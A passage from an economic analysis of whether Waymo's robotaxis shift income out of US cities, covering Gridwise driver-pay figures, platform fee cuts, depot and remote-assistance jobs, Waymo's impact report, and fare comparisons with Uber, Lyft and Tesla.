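The American evidence comes mostly from Gridwise, which has published three sets of figures on robotaxi cities since 2025. The Rideshare Guy's *New Data Shows AVs Are Cutting Into Rideshare Driver Pay* summarizes the first, which covers the year to July 2025. Gridwise (2026) announced the second in January, and The Rideshare Guy's *Gridwise Data Shows AVs Starting to Bite Into Human Rideshare* breaks down the results by city. The latest set, Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, covers two years and focuses more on platform fees.

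| | Hourly pay, July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay, Q4 2024 to Q4 2025 | Platform fee rate, Q2 2024 to Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −1.7% | −46.3% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −3.7% | −3.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | −0.4% | −12.9% |
| Austin | −5.3% | no decline | −18.4% |
| Atlanta | not included | no decline | −28.7% |
| National comparison | +1.0% | +1.8% | +6.9% |

Drivers' hourly pay fell in all four cities in the first set while rising slightly nationwide. The reasons for the decline differed from city to city, so it is weaker evidence for the critics than it first appears. Gridwise's figures for hourly pay and utilization can be combined to estimate how much pay per hour with a passenger changed.

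| July 2024 to July 2025 | Hourly pay | Utilization | Implied pay per hour with a passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | −6.9% | −3.1% | −3.9% |
| Austin | −5.3% | +1.3% | −6.5% |
| Los Angeles | −4.7% | −8.6% | +4.3% |
| Phoenix | −3.8% | +1.4% | −5.1% |
| Nationwide | +1.0% | −2.9% | +4.0% |

If robotaxis simply took passengers from drivers, drivers would spend more time waiting. Only Los Angeles clearly fits that pattern. Utilization there fell about three times as much as it did nationally, while pay per hour with a passenger rose about as much as it did elsewhere.

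Drivers in Austin and Phoenix were slightly busier but earned less. In Phoenix, part of the reason may be lower incentives, the extra payments platforms offer to attract drivers. Incentives per trip fell by more than 64% there, compared with 47.1% nationwide and only about 33% in Austin.

Utilization didn't fall more where Waymo had a larger share of rides, either. Truslow and Higgins estimated that in June 2025 Waymo had about 20.5% of rides in its San Francisco service area but only 2.4% in its Los Angeles service area. Yet utilization fell only about as much in San Francisco as in the rest of the country, while it fell much more, by 8.6%, across the Los Angeles region. Some San Francisco drivers may have quit, leaving more passengers for the others. But a service with 2.4% of rides in part of the Los Angeles region is unlikely to have caused most of the fall there.

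In late 2025, hourly pay was still falling in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, but more slowly than before, and it wasn't falling in Austin or Atlanta. If robotaxis were the main cause, the declines should probably have become steeper as Waymo added cars. However, the periods overlap, and because each figure is a change from a year earlier, pay can still be low even when the decline is smaller.

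### Why trips per hour can mislead

In its January announcement, Gridwise emphasized trips per hour, which fell 5.32% in the five robotaxi cities and 2.56% nationwide. The drop was larger than the national average in four of the five cities and was nearly 10% in Los Angeles.

Fewer trips don't necessarily mean less work, because the trips may be longer. In Los Angeles, hourly pay fell by 3.7% while trips per hour fell by nearly 10%, so pay per trip must have risen by about 7%. The same calculation for the whole country gives a rise of about 4.5%.

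Waymo may have caused some of this change without leaving drivers idle. Its California rides average only 4.25 miles, so it may take mostly short trips and leave drivers with a larger share of long ones. Quartz notes that pay per trip rose in most robotaxi cities in late 2025, but that the available data don't show whether the cause was higher fares, more generous pay from platforms or a different mix of rides.

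Hourly pay is a better guide than trips per hour to what drivers earn, though both leave out the drivers who quit.

### Higher pay in San Francisco

Gridwise's latest figures seem to contradict its earlier ones. Drivers in San Francisco earned 16% more in the second quarter of 2026 than two years earlier. The median platform fee rate there fell from 19.0% to 10.2%, while riders paid a median price of $16.95 in both quarters.

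Fees also fell in the other four robotaxi cities. In Atlanta, the median fee rate went from 18.4% to 13.1%. Across the five cities, the median fee per trip dropped from $2.61 to $2.25, while the national median rose to $3.54.

The platforms also changed how they pay drivers. In robotaxi cities, average bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 per trip, while what Gridwise calls incentive pay fell from $0.41 to $0.18, for a net increase of 70 cents per trip.

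Lower fees can make up for some lost rides. The median fee in San Francisco fell from $3.10 to $1.64. If drivers had been paid 60% of the median price, or $10.17 a ride, and received the full $1.46 reduction, their pay would rise to $11.63 a ride. They could then lose about one ride in eight without a fall in total gross pay. However, some of the money may have gone elsewhere, because insurance and other charges also affect what is left for the driver.

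The fee cuts would also strengthen the first premise, because more of a human-driven fare would become local income. In Atlanta, the driver would keep about $1 more of a $20 fare at the lower fee rate. If competition from Waymo forced the platforms to accept lower fees, drivers would benefit in a way that a count of lost rides leaves out.

It is plausible that Waymo forced the fee cuts. A platform facing a new competitor can't easily raise its prices, and if its drivers leave, riders wait longer and may switch to Waymo. Taking a smaller fee lets the platform pay drivers more without charging riders more.

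But Waymo's market share doesn't explain why the cuts varied so much. YipitData estimated that robotaxis had 15% of bookings by value in both San Francisco and Los Angeles, and 16% in Phoenix (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США*). Yet the fee rate fell by 46.3% in San Francisco, 12.9% in Phoenix and 3.3% in Los Angeles. Competition between Uber and Lyft, or local insurance costs, could explain much of the difference.

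### How the American figures fit together

The findings seem to conflict partly because they cover different periods. Hourly pay in San Francisco fell in 2025, while the 16% rise in quarterly pay runs to the middle of 2026. Pay also rose across the country. Drivers' gross pay per working hour was $24.41 in the second quarter of 2026, up 7.3% from a year earlier, according to Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft*. Some of San Francisco's increase is therefore probably unrelated to robotaxis.

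Timing alone probably doesn't explain the whole difference. If hourly pay fell by 6.9% in the first year and drivers' hours stayed the same, pay would have had to rise by about 25% in the second year to end up 16% above where it started. That would be more than three times the national increase. Longer hours or a change in who was driving probably account for some of the difference.

Drivers' average earnings can rise when lower earners quit, even if no remaining driver earns more. Suppose a city has 50 drivers who earn $1,000 a quarter and 50 who earn $9,000, for an average of $5,000. If 17 of the lower earners quit and everyone else earns the same as before, the average rises about 16%, to about $5,820, while the drivers' total pay falls about 3%.

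This could easily happen in ride-hailing, where many people drive only a little. Bird (2025) says in *Lyft's autonomous revolution* that 91% of Lyft's drivers work less than 20 hours a week.

In Los Angeles, by contrast, drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported by Tidmarsh (2026) in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*. This agrees with the earlier declines in utilization, trips per hour and hourly pay, and the platforms' fee rates barely fell there. Of the five cities, Los Angeles provides the most consistent evidence for the critics.

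But pay in Los Angeles had been falling long before Waymo came. Sergio Avedian, a consultant who drives there and writes for The Rideshare Guy, told the Daily Bruin (2025) that he had earned about $60 an hour when he started eight years earlier and could now barely make $25. He blamed the platforms for cutting drivers' pay as they struggled to make a profit. One driver's memory isn't a reliable measure of the whole market, but it is a reason not to attribute every later decline to Waymo.

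### What drivers, Uber and Lyft report

Drivers usually report larger declines than Gridwise's averages show. In Austin, The Rideshare Guy interviewed several veteran drivers, and some said their earnings had fallen by 30% to 40% in a year. Almost all of them saw Waymo's arrival as the turning point. Gridwise found a 5.3% decline in hourly pay.

Both could be accurate if the losses were concentrated. If drivers who did a fifth of the work in Austin accounted for the entire decline, their hourly pay would have fallen by about 26%. Drivers who mostly worked downtown, where they competed directly with Waymo, might have lost far more than those who served the suburbs.

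A loss of 30% to 40% is still hard to attribute to Waymo, because it had only about 100 cars in Austin at the time. The Rideshare Guy suggests that drivers' perceptions may matter more than the data. Perceptions can explain why drivers organize, but they are not evidence of how much income a city has lost.

Atlanta's drivers have made similar complaints to the city council, where their union argued that robotaxi companies should help pay for displaced workers to find new jobs. Axios reported that the union's anecdotes and screenshots of lower pay come from a WhatsApp group for members. Drivers whose pay has fallen are probably more likely to post a screenshot than those whose pay hasn't changed.

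Axios also notes that Waymo's Atlanta operation is no longer small. Its cars had driven more than 5.4 million miles there without a human driver by the end of March 2026.

Gridwise's figures give some support to the claim by Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that drivers in Atlanta and Austin are earning more. In late 2025, hourly pay fell in the three cities where Waymo had its own app, but not in Atlanta or Austin, where riders booked it through Uber. Uber also decided to recruit fewer drivers there, which should leave more rides for each driver. But Waymo had far fewer cars in those two cities than in California, which could also explain the difference.

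Even if Khosrowshahi is right, drivers' total pay could have fallen. If the number of drivers fell by 15% and each remaining driver earned 5% more, total pay would fall by about 11%. People who were never recruited wouldn't appear in the union's screenshots either, because they have no earlier earnings to compare.

Lyft has published figures on rides but not on total pay. *CEO David Risher's annual letter to shareholders* (2026) says that Lyft rides with human drivers grew by almost 10% in a year in the San Francisco region, faster than in comparable cities. Waymo and other companies provided millions of robotaxi rides in the San Francisco region in the last quarter of 2025.

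This is good evidence that robotaxis haven't caused a collapse in human-driven rides at Lyft. It doesn't show that drivers in the region got more work overall, because Lyft may have taken some of the rides from Uber. The San Francisco region also extends well beyond the areas where Waymo was most common.

A year earlier, Bird had reported that ride-hailing in Phoenix and San Francisco was growing faster than the national average. If those figures include robotaxi rides, the market could have grown while drivers got less work. Bird argues that robotaxis will increase demand for everyone, but also expects drivers to "start to feel the impact" as robotaxis provide more of the rides.

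### Why the national average is a poor comparison

Gridwise warns that its latest analysis "can't separate the effect of AV service from other market factors". A simple difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the national change in pay from a city's change. In the first set of figures, this gives a fall of 7.9 percentage points for San Francisco. That is Waymo's effect only if pay in San Francisco would have risen at the national rate without Waymo.

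There are good reasons to doubt that drivers' earnings in robotaxi cities would have matched the national average without robotaxis. Waymo started mostly in large cities, where earnings were falling anyway. Gig workers' earnings fell in 12 of 15 major US metropolitan areas in 2025, according to The Rideshare Guy. Gridwise counted only five areas with robotaxis that year, so at least seven of the declines were in areas without robotaxis by its count. The earnings figures may include delivery workers, but they suggest that other large cities would be a much better comparison than the national average.

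Comparing robotaxi cities with a national average would make Waymo's effect look too small, because the average includes those cities. Suppose a fifth of the country's driving takes place in robotaxi cities, where pay falls by 5%, while pay rises by 3% everywhere else. The national average then rises by 1.4%, so pay in robotaxi cities appears to fall behind by 6.4 points, when the gap with the rest of the country is 8 points.

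City averages also include many drivers who rarely enter Waymo's territory, which makes the gap look smaller. If drivers leave San Francisco to work in Sacramento, they may reduce pay there too, which would have the same effect.

Gridwise's data cover more than 800 million trips and $8.5 billion in earnings. That makes its averages more precise, but it doesn't remove the differences between San Francisco and the rest of the country. Because there are only five robotaxi cities, an unusual event in one of them can change the result.

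The American figures therefore don't show how much Waymo has reduced drivers' pay, or whether it has reduced it at all. The evidence of a reduction is stronger in Los Angeles than elsewhere, but still inconclusive. The average driver in the areas Waymo serves could plausibly have lost a few percent of their pay, and people who worked mainly in those areas or stopped driving could have lost much more.

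### A study that could isolate Waymo's effect

A better study would follow all drivers, including those who quit, and compare neighborhoods that Waymo entered at different times. Li and colleagues' study of Lyft's pay guarantee is a useful model because it made the same kind of comparison between drivers.

For neighborhood z in month t, researchers could estimate

ln(Y_zt) = a_z + b_t + βR_zt + e_zt,

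where Y is the total amount that all drivers earn from rides there, and R is the number of robotaxi rides for every 100 human-driven rides before Waymo arrived. The term a accounts for lasting differences between neighborhoods, b for changes that affect all of them in the same month, and e for everything else.

We need to estimate β, the proportional change in drivers' total pay for each additional robotaxi ride per 100 rides. If every robotaxi ride replaced an average human-driven ride, β would be about −0.01, so 10 robotaxi rides per 100 would reduce total pay by about 10%. If only 30% of them did, β would be about −0.003, provided that pay per ride stayed the same. Lower platform fees would move β closer to zero, and fewer good rides for drivers would make it more negative. The same method could separately estimate the effects on the number of drivers, their hours and their hourly pay.

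The statewide ride totals that Hubbard uses are too broad for this purpose, so the researchers would need Waymo's rides by neighborhood and the pay records of both Uber and Lyft. They would also need to know where drivers worked before Waymo arrived, because some would respond by working elsewhere.

The study should run for at least a year. Li and colleagues found that the effects of Lyft's guarantee gradually shrank. The effects of robotaxis could instead grow as Waymo adds cars.

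Waymo's effect on drivers' earnings is hard to measure mainly because the company chooses where to operate. If it expands into neighborhoods where demand is already rising, drivers' pay may rise there too, and a simple comparison would understate the harm. Sudden, unplanned changes could help researchers isolate the effect, such as Waymo's suspension of freeway driving in November 2026. If Waymo had been taking drivers' work, their income from long trips in the affected cities should have risen after the suspension, relative to their income from short trips there and from long trips elsewhere. But Waymo may have moved its cars to shorter rides, so researchers would have to measure changes in income from both long and short trips.

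Wuhan has had an even larger interruption in robotaxi service. After several Apollo Go cars stopped abruptly in traffic in March 2026 and stranded passengers for hours, the fleet was off the city's streets for months during an investigation, according to AINauten's *Could AI take your job?*. If robotaxis were still holding down taxi drivers' income in Wuhan, that income should have risen during those months compared with similar cities.

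## Where the money from a robotaxi fare goes

The third premise is that little of a robotaxi fare becomes local income. No driver gets a share of it, but someone still has to clean, charge and repair the car, and most of that work has to happen nearby. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston argue in *Shifting, Not Shrinking* (2023) that automation changes the work of running a taxi service instead of eliminating it. In GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), Kaplan warns that it is easy to "forget about all the other pieces that the driver was providing before".

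### What it costs to run the car

Waymo doesn't publish its costs per car. The technology site Live in the Future estimated them for both the Jaguar I-Pace, Waymo's older car, and the Ojai. The per-ride column below divides the Ojai's costs by 24 rides a day, the average in California.

| Cost | I-Pace, per year | Ojai, per year | Ojai, per ride | Becomes local income? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car and sensors | $43,750 | $25,000 | $2.85 | Almost none |
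| Insurance | $8,000 | $8,000 | $0.91 | Little |
| Charging | $1,825 | $1,825 | $0.21 | Some |
| Maintenance | $5,000 | $4,000 | $0.46 | Labor, but not parts |
| Remote assistance | $1,867 | $1,867 | $0.21 | None in most cities |
| Operations and cleaning | $5,000 | $5,000 | $0.57 | Most |
| **Total** | **$65,442** | **$45,692** | **$5.22** | |

The largest cost is the car, and that money leaves the city at once. The estimate spreads the price over four years, which implies about $175,000 for an I-Pace and $100,000 for an Ojai. (The same site elsewhere puts the Ojai at about $75,000.)

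These figures are rough, and several look too low. The charging cost is based on 120 miles a day, but Waymo's California cars averaged up to 170 in the third quarter of 2026. The remote-assistance cost is 70 salaries of $80,000 divided among 3,000 cars, but 70 is the number of agents on duty at any one time, so the payroll must be several times larger. The $5,000 per car each year for operations and cleaning would pay for only about one full-time worker per 12 cars at San Francisco wages.

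The estimate also leaves out depot rent, customer support, software and Waymo's offices. That is why a ride can appear to cost $5 while the company loses billions of dollars.

Cost per ride depends heavily on how busy the car is. At 12 rides a day instead of 24, the Ojai's costs would come to $10.43 a ride. *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) adds up the costs of a robotaxi and a traditional taxi, including labor, and compares them. In this kind of model, whether robotaxis can compete depends most on how much each car is used.

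### Who cleans and charges the cars

Most depot workers work for companies other than Waymo. In San Francisco, many work for Transdev US, a transportation contractor. Avomo runs the fleets that Waymo offers through Uber in Austin and Atlanta, according to AV Fleet Tech. Waymo chose Moove, which manages electric fleets, for Miami and the car rental company Avis Budget for Dallas, Fortune (2025) reported. Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive looks after the Nashville cars, whichever app the rider uses.

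These contracts matter for local income because the workers' wages mostly stay in the area, while the contractor's profit goes to its owners, who may live anywhere.

*Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the work. It is an interview with an anonymous contractor, published in Bay Area Current, which is openly hostile to Waymo. The worker parked cars in the right zones of San Francisco depots, checked them while they charged, and dealt with faults. *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026), a French summary, describes the technical side as simple. It often meant switching a car off and back on half an hour later, or moving it a few centimeters to get it working again. Handlers also cleaned sensors and collected data from the cars. Mechanics, who were not contractors, worked in a separate shop.

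Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* reports that handlers earned $29 an hour after a week of training. They moved between depots and learned where they would be working only two hours before a shift. The pay is plausible, since Hertz's *Autonomous Vehicle Depot Operator*, an advertisement for similar work on Uber's robotaxi program in Mountain View, lists pay of $25 an hour or more.

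Full-time work at $29 an hour comes to about $60,000 a year. HR&A Advisors estimated that Uber drivers in Chicago netted about $23 an hour in 2024, but wages are higher in the Bay Area than in Chicago, so the gap is weak evidence of which job pays better. However, a depot worker doesn't have to supply a car and earns the same on a slow night as on a busy one.

Some drivers have already moved into these jobs. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) describes Business Insider's interviews with two of them in Nashville. Chauncy Thompson preferred the depot partly for its steady hours. Jonathan Baines, who had driven for Lyft for more than a decade, missed talking to passengers but liked the new work better. Lyft arranged the interviews, so less satisfied workers may have been left out.

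Lyft said that half of the full-time workers it had hired so far for its new Nashville depot were current or former Lyft drivers. It planned to create more than 70 positions in the area in 2026, so about 35 would go to drivers if that proportion held. Those jobs would help the drivers who got them, but they couldn't make up for a large loss of work across the city.

### How many workers each car needs

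Nashville is the best place to estimate the number of depot workers per car, but the ratio could fall as the fleet grows. The city had just over 100 Waymos in September 2026, so 70 workers would be about 0.7 per car. Axios' *Why Lyft could be Waymo's ideal ride-hailing partner* (2026) reported that Flexdrive would service hundreds of vehicles there. With 300 cars, the same staff would be about 0.23 per car.

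The estimate for San Francisco falls in between. Jalopnik reported about 70 workers per depot, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 200 cars at one depot on a Wednesday afternoon, which suggests about 0.35 workers per car. The true ratio could be lower, because the count missed any cars out on the road, or higher, because the mechanics work elsewhere.

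Both cities seem to have more workers per car than the 0.19 in Chamber of Progress's projection, which also counts people who build the vehicles. Waymo may need fewer workers per car as its depots become more efficient.

Even 0.35 workers per car is far fewer than the number of drivers a robotaxi can replace. Based on Gridwise's averages, a driver completes about 1.5 trips per working hour, or about 67 in a 43.5-hour week. A Waymo in California provides about 168 rides a week, which is the work of two and a half full-time drivers. If every ride replaced a human-driven one, the city would gain one depot job for every seven full-time driving jobs it lost. If only 30% did, it would gain about one depot job for every two driving jobs lost.

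In a letter to Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, Waymo also listed electricians, construction workers, security staff and professional drivers who test the cars among its local jobs. Many of these jobs are temporary. For example, building a charging depot takes far more electricians than maintaining it.

### Remote and roadside help

Remote assistance provides almost no income in most of the cities where Waymo sells rides. Waymo said in a letter published by Senator Markey's office that about half of its remote agents work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Phoenix may therefore get some of this income, but Atlanta and Tampa get none. Of the robotaxi companies that answered Markey's questions, only Waymo used overseas remote staff, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

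Agents give the cars information or advice but don't steer them. A car sends a request when its software is uncertain about something, and it can reject the agent's answer. Many requests are as simple as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. Waymo says the car resolves most requests itself before an agent answers. A specialized US team handles collisions, police and towing.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty at a time in February 2026, when the company had 3,000 cars and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 full-time workers, or one for every ten cars, and comes to 1.8 minutes of paid time per ride. If all the agents earned $30 an hour, they would cost about 90 cents a ride, but the staff in the Philippines probably earn much less.

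Remote-assistance stops, roughly four per 100 rides in California, account for only a small part of this work. There were about 1,760 a day in the third quarter. If each took an agent five minutes, an average of six agents at a time could have handled the whole state. Hubbard found 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, so empty driving also requires remote help.

Roadside work has to be local, but there is little of it and it can pay badly. If a passenger leaves a door open, the car can't drive away, and tow operators have earned about $22 for closing the door, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Has to Pay People $22 to Close Stuck Robotaxi Doors*. Fortune (2026) reported that gig workers can spend up to an hour looking for the car. Waymo called the problem "not too common".

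### How much of the fare stays in the city

The estimates below use a $20 fare, close to the $19.69 that ThePricer gives as Waymo's average in a late-2025 Bay Area study. They assume an established service in a city where Waymo has no offices and each car gives 24 rides a day. The amounts for "Other local income" are also assumptions, and cover repair work, roadside help, and the parts of depot rent and electricity bills that go to residents.

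| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot workers per car | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| Annual pay per worker | $45,000 | $52,000 | $60,000 |
| Depot pay per ride | $1.03 | $2.08 | $3.42 |
| Other local income per ride | $0.30 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| **Local income as a share of the fare** | **7%** | **13%** | **23%** |

In the middle case, about $2.70 of a robotaxi fare becomes local income, compared with $8.70 from a human-driven ride at the same price. Each replaced ride therefore costs the area about $6, before counting re-spending. Even the high estimate of the local share for a robotaxi, 23%, is below the low estimate for an Uber or Lyft, 29%.

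The third premise is therefore probably true of an established service, though "little" doesn't mean "nothing". The estimate depends most on the numbers of workers and rides per car, and Waymo could settle both by publishing figures for each city.

Local pay per ride can be much higher when a service is new. Suppose a depot employs 70 people at $45,000 a year to look after 100 cars, and each car provides ten rides a day. Depot pay would then be $8.63 a ride, about as much as the local income from a human-driven ride. If the same staff later looked after 300 cars providing 24 rides a day each, depot pay would fall to $1.20 a ride. A city that judged Waymo by its first year would therefore greatly overestimate how much each ride contributes to local wages in the long run.

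### Waymo's economic report on San Francisco

Waymo's own figures for San Francisco seem to count against the claim that driverless rides move wages out of local economies. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a presentation by Waymo policy manager Magee, summarizes the company's first Economic Impact Report. The report says that Waymo created or supported 2,100 jobs in the city in 2024, resulting in $230 million of employment-related income and $290 million of economic output. The slides credit the research to Waymo and the consulting firm AECOM.

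AECOM explains its method in a related study, Waymo's *2025 Tourism Impact Report* (2025). The firm used an input-output model, which traces how one industry's spending becomes other industries' income. Such models count three kinds of effects:

- Direct effects are a company's own operations, such as the wages of its staff.
- Indirect effects come from suppliers, such as a local firm that sells cleaning products to a depot.
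- Induced effects come from workers spending their wages, for example at restaurants.

The model applies fixed multipliers to direct activity to estimate the total. AECOM used a version that also includes related investment and government spending, which makes the total larger.

This method measures how much activity is connected to a company, not how much the city would lose without it. If a rider takes a $20 Waymo instead of a $20 Uber, the model can count the fare as a contribution to the economy even though the rider would have spent the money on a ride anyway. The tourism study doesn't mention subtracting the income that drivers lose. The Economic Impact Report probably doesn't subtract it either, since its totals are for jobs that Waymo "creates or supports".

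In San Francisco, though, the $230 million estimate probably has a bigger problem than the missing subtraction. Waymo had provided at most about five million rides in all its cities by the end of 2024. If three million of them took place in San Francisco in 2024 and 90% replaced human-driven rides, the area would have lost about $23 million of local income at $8.70 per replaced ride, or about $35 million after re-spending. Even this deliberately high estimate is only 15% of the $230 million.

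A larger problem is that most of the $230 million can't have come from fares. At $20 each, five million rides would have brought in $100 million across all of Waymo's cities and years. The rest must have come mainly from investors.

Much of this money probably paid office staff. The report's totals imply about $110,000 of income per job, twice the $55,000 in the tourism study. Income also makes up 79% of output, compared with 40% in the tourism study, which would make sense if salaries were the company's main local expense. ZipRecruiter (2026) lists a Waymo operations job in San Francisco at $226,000 to $278,000. If each of the 2,100 jobs paid either $250,000 or $55,000, about 600 would have to pay $250,000 to bring the average to $110,000.

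According to the slides, the total includes jobs at Waymo, but they don't show how many are office jobs. The count covers only the City and County of San Francisco, so it should exclude staff at the Mountain View headquarters. But Waymo has engineering offices elsewhere in the Bay Area, according to University of Miami (2026), and the count would presumably include staff at any offices in the city.

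Those engineers develop software for every city where Waymo operates. The Bay Area gets their salaries because the company is based there, and would probably get them even if Waymo offered no rides there. So San Francisco may well gain from Waymo overall, but that is almost no evidence of whether Atlanta or Tampa will. Part of each fare in those two cities helps pay for software developed in the Bay Area, while the jobs created locally are mostly at depots. In Atlanta, any share of the fare that Uber keeps also goes to San Francisco.

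### Who pays while Waymo loses money

Waymo's losses complicate the claim that its fares take money out of cities. If fares don't cover its costs, investors must be paying the difference, and some of that money might reach local workers. A city could then receive more from Waymo than its residents pay in fares.

Alphabet's Other Bets division had an operating loss of $7.52 billion in 2025, and Live in the Future attributes 60% to 75% of it to Waymo, or about $4.5 billion to $5.6 billion. Over the year's 15 million rides, that is a loss of $300 to $375 a ride. Waymo's share is a guess, and it includes a one-time charge of $2.1 billion for employee stock. Without that charge, the estimated loss would still be at least $160 a ride.

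Very little of investors' money seems to have gone to depots. Running 3,000 I-Paces for a year would cost roughly $200 million, at about $65,000 each, or about $245 million with enough added staff to reach 0.35 workers per car. Fares from 15 million rides at $20 each would have brought in $300 million. Even allowing for depot rent, passengers probably covered most of the cost of running the cars, while investors mainly paid for engineering, stock awards and expansion. Much of the investors' money went to the Bay Area.

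The argument is much stronger for a city where Waymo is just starting. Test drivers and builders earn wages before the first passenger pays a fare, so outside investors cover the whole cost. Ross (2026) reported that Flexdrive has been turning a former postal property in Nashville into an 83,043-square-foot depot. The construction money that goes to local builders is a gain for the city, but it stops when the work is finished. After that, the city receives net outside money only in years when Waymo and its contractors spend more there than they collect in fares.

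This gain will shrink as Waymo becomes more efficient. McKinsey's *The road to affordable autonomous mobility* projects that a robotaxi's cost per mile could fall by more than half between 2025 and 2030. Cheaper computer chips would not reduce what workers in Tampa earn, because the money spent on chips was already leaving the city. But McKinsey also expects cars to need less maintenance and drive more miles, which would mean fewer hours of local work per ride.

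Once Waymo makes a profit, local income depends partly on competition. Suppose depot work per ride falls by half and the fare stays at $20. In the middle case, local income would drop from about $2.70 a ride to $1.60, and investors would keep the savings. If rivals such as Tesla and Zoox forced Waymo to cut fares, depot workers would still earn less per ride, but some of the savings would go to riders in the city.

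## Rider savings, drivers' next jobs and the net effect on a city

On the middle estimates, the local economy loses about $6 of income when a robotaxi ride replaces a $20 human-driven ride, assuming the driver earns nothing else and the rider pays the same fare. The fourth premise is that drivers who lose work do not earn as much elsewhere. The fifth is that savings to riders and other gains do not make up the difference.

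### What drivers can earn instead

Most other jobs have fixed hours, and many drivers care a great deal about choosing their own. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much drivers value this flexibility, using hourly records of nearly 200,000 drivers on UberX, Uber's standard service, between September 2015 and April 2016.

The method relies on the reservation wage, the lowest pay at which someone will work in a given hour. If a driver works when she expects $15 an hour but stays home when she could expect $25, her reservation wage must have changed between those hours. Her surplus is the amount by which her pay exceeds her reservation wage.

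Suppose driving pays $21 an hour. A driver would accept as little as $12 for an hour on a quiet Tuesday morning, but would need at least $40 for an hour when her child is sick. If she can choose her hours, she works only the Tuesday hour and earns $9 more than her minimum. A job that required both hours at the same pay would leave her $10 worse off than not working, so she would turn it down.

Chen and colleagues found that drivers got more than twice the surplus they would have had in less flexible work. In an earlier version, Chen, Chevalier and colleagues (2017) estimated that drivers offered only inflexible hours at the same hourly pay would work, and therefore earn, less than a third as much.

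But a third is a pessimistic guess for today's drivers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose Uber probably value flexibility more than most workers do, and they cite a study by Mas and Pallais in which applicants for call-center jobs would, on average, give up little pay for it. Full-time drivers, who earn more than half the money, may find a regular shift easier to accept. Food delivery also offers drivers flexible work. One of the Chen paper's four authors worked for Uber and another held Uber stock options, though Uber could review the paper only for its use of confidential data.

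Many drivers also appear to have alternatives they like almost as much, since Hall notes that their hours respond strongly to small changes in pay. Someone who quits over a 5% pay cut can't have been much better off driving. But the alternative may be an evening at home, which has value to the driver and brings no money into the city.

There is little evidence on what drivers do after they stop driving. In the tax records from Uber's early years, few of the lower-earning taxi drivers who quit took other jobs. No comparable data yet track people who stop driving in a city where Waymo operates. *Waymo Comes to San Diego* (2026), a local blog post, reports that employment at San Francisco taxi and limousine companies rose 7% in 2024 and total compensation rose 14%. Those figures probably leave out most Uber and Lyft drivers, who are contractors, so they are weak evidence that displaced drivers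 found work.

A steady job may not replace driving even at the same annual pay. Chen and colleagues cite bank-account data suggesting that people do more platform work when their other earnings fall. For example, a warehouse worker who loses a month of shifts can drive for Uber until the shifts return, but can't easily find another employer for just that month. Chen and colleagues also cite a survey in which only 10% of employers let most or all of their staff change their start and finish times from day to day.

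Counting former drivers' new wages can also overstate how much income the city recovers. If a driver takes a restaurant job that another resident would have filled, the city's income rises only by whatever that resident earns in another job. The overstatement is largest where jobs are scarce.

The fourth premise is therefore probably true for many drivers, but the size of their loss is very uncertain. A reasonable estimate is that other income replaces between about a third and 90% of a driver's lost earnings.

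### Waymo's fares and Uber's

Waymo still costs more on average, so riders generally have no savings to spend. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, has published two large studies of the San Francisco area. The second covered nearly 95,000 rides between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026, according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026). The first column comes from *Waymo Comes to San Diego* and the second from The Rideshare Guy.

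| Average fare | April 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 |
| Tesla | not included | $8.17 |

Waymo's premium over Uber fell from $4.85 to $2.22, mostly because Uber's fares went up. The later study also included the holidays, when demand is unusual. Riders waited about two and a half minutes longer for a Waymo than for an Uber.

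Tips narrow the remaining price gap, because robotaxi passengers have no driver to tip. With Gridwise's average tip of $1.58, an Uber cost $19.05, 64 cents less than a Waymo. A Waymo may already be cheaper for people who tip generously.

In June 2026, Waymo began inviting some frequent riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to join a $29.99 monthly plan that returns 10% in credits, as Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*. At the average fare, a member would need 16 rides a month to recover the fee. Even without the fee, the credits would lower the average fare only to about $17.72, still slightly more than Uber's before tips.

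Tesla's price shows how large the savings could become. Tesla charged an average of $1.99 per kilometer, less than half what the other three companies charged, according to Obi (2026). But its cars still carried a human safety driver, and the average wait was about 15 minutes. According to Axios, Tesla was probably subsidizing the rides, as Uber and Lyft did in their early years, though its cars may also be cheaper to run because they have fewer sensors.

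Waymo might also save money for people who never use it, by pushing down the price of human-driven rides. Gridwise found that the median price of a human-driven ride in San Francisco was the same in the spring of 2026 as two years earlier, although the average price in Obi's studies rose in between. If Waymo provided one ride in five and competition took 50 cents off each of the other four, riders would save $2 on those four rides for every robotaxi ride. The city would gain if the platforms covered this out of their fees, but if they cut drivers' pay instead, the money would mostly move from one group of residents to another.

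Nobody has measured the net effect on a city. If we count only direct fares, the fifth premise holds in the Bay Area for now, because the average Waymo passenger there saves no money.

### Why a better ride isn't local income

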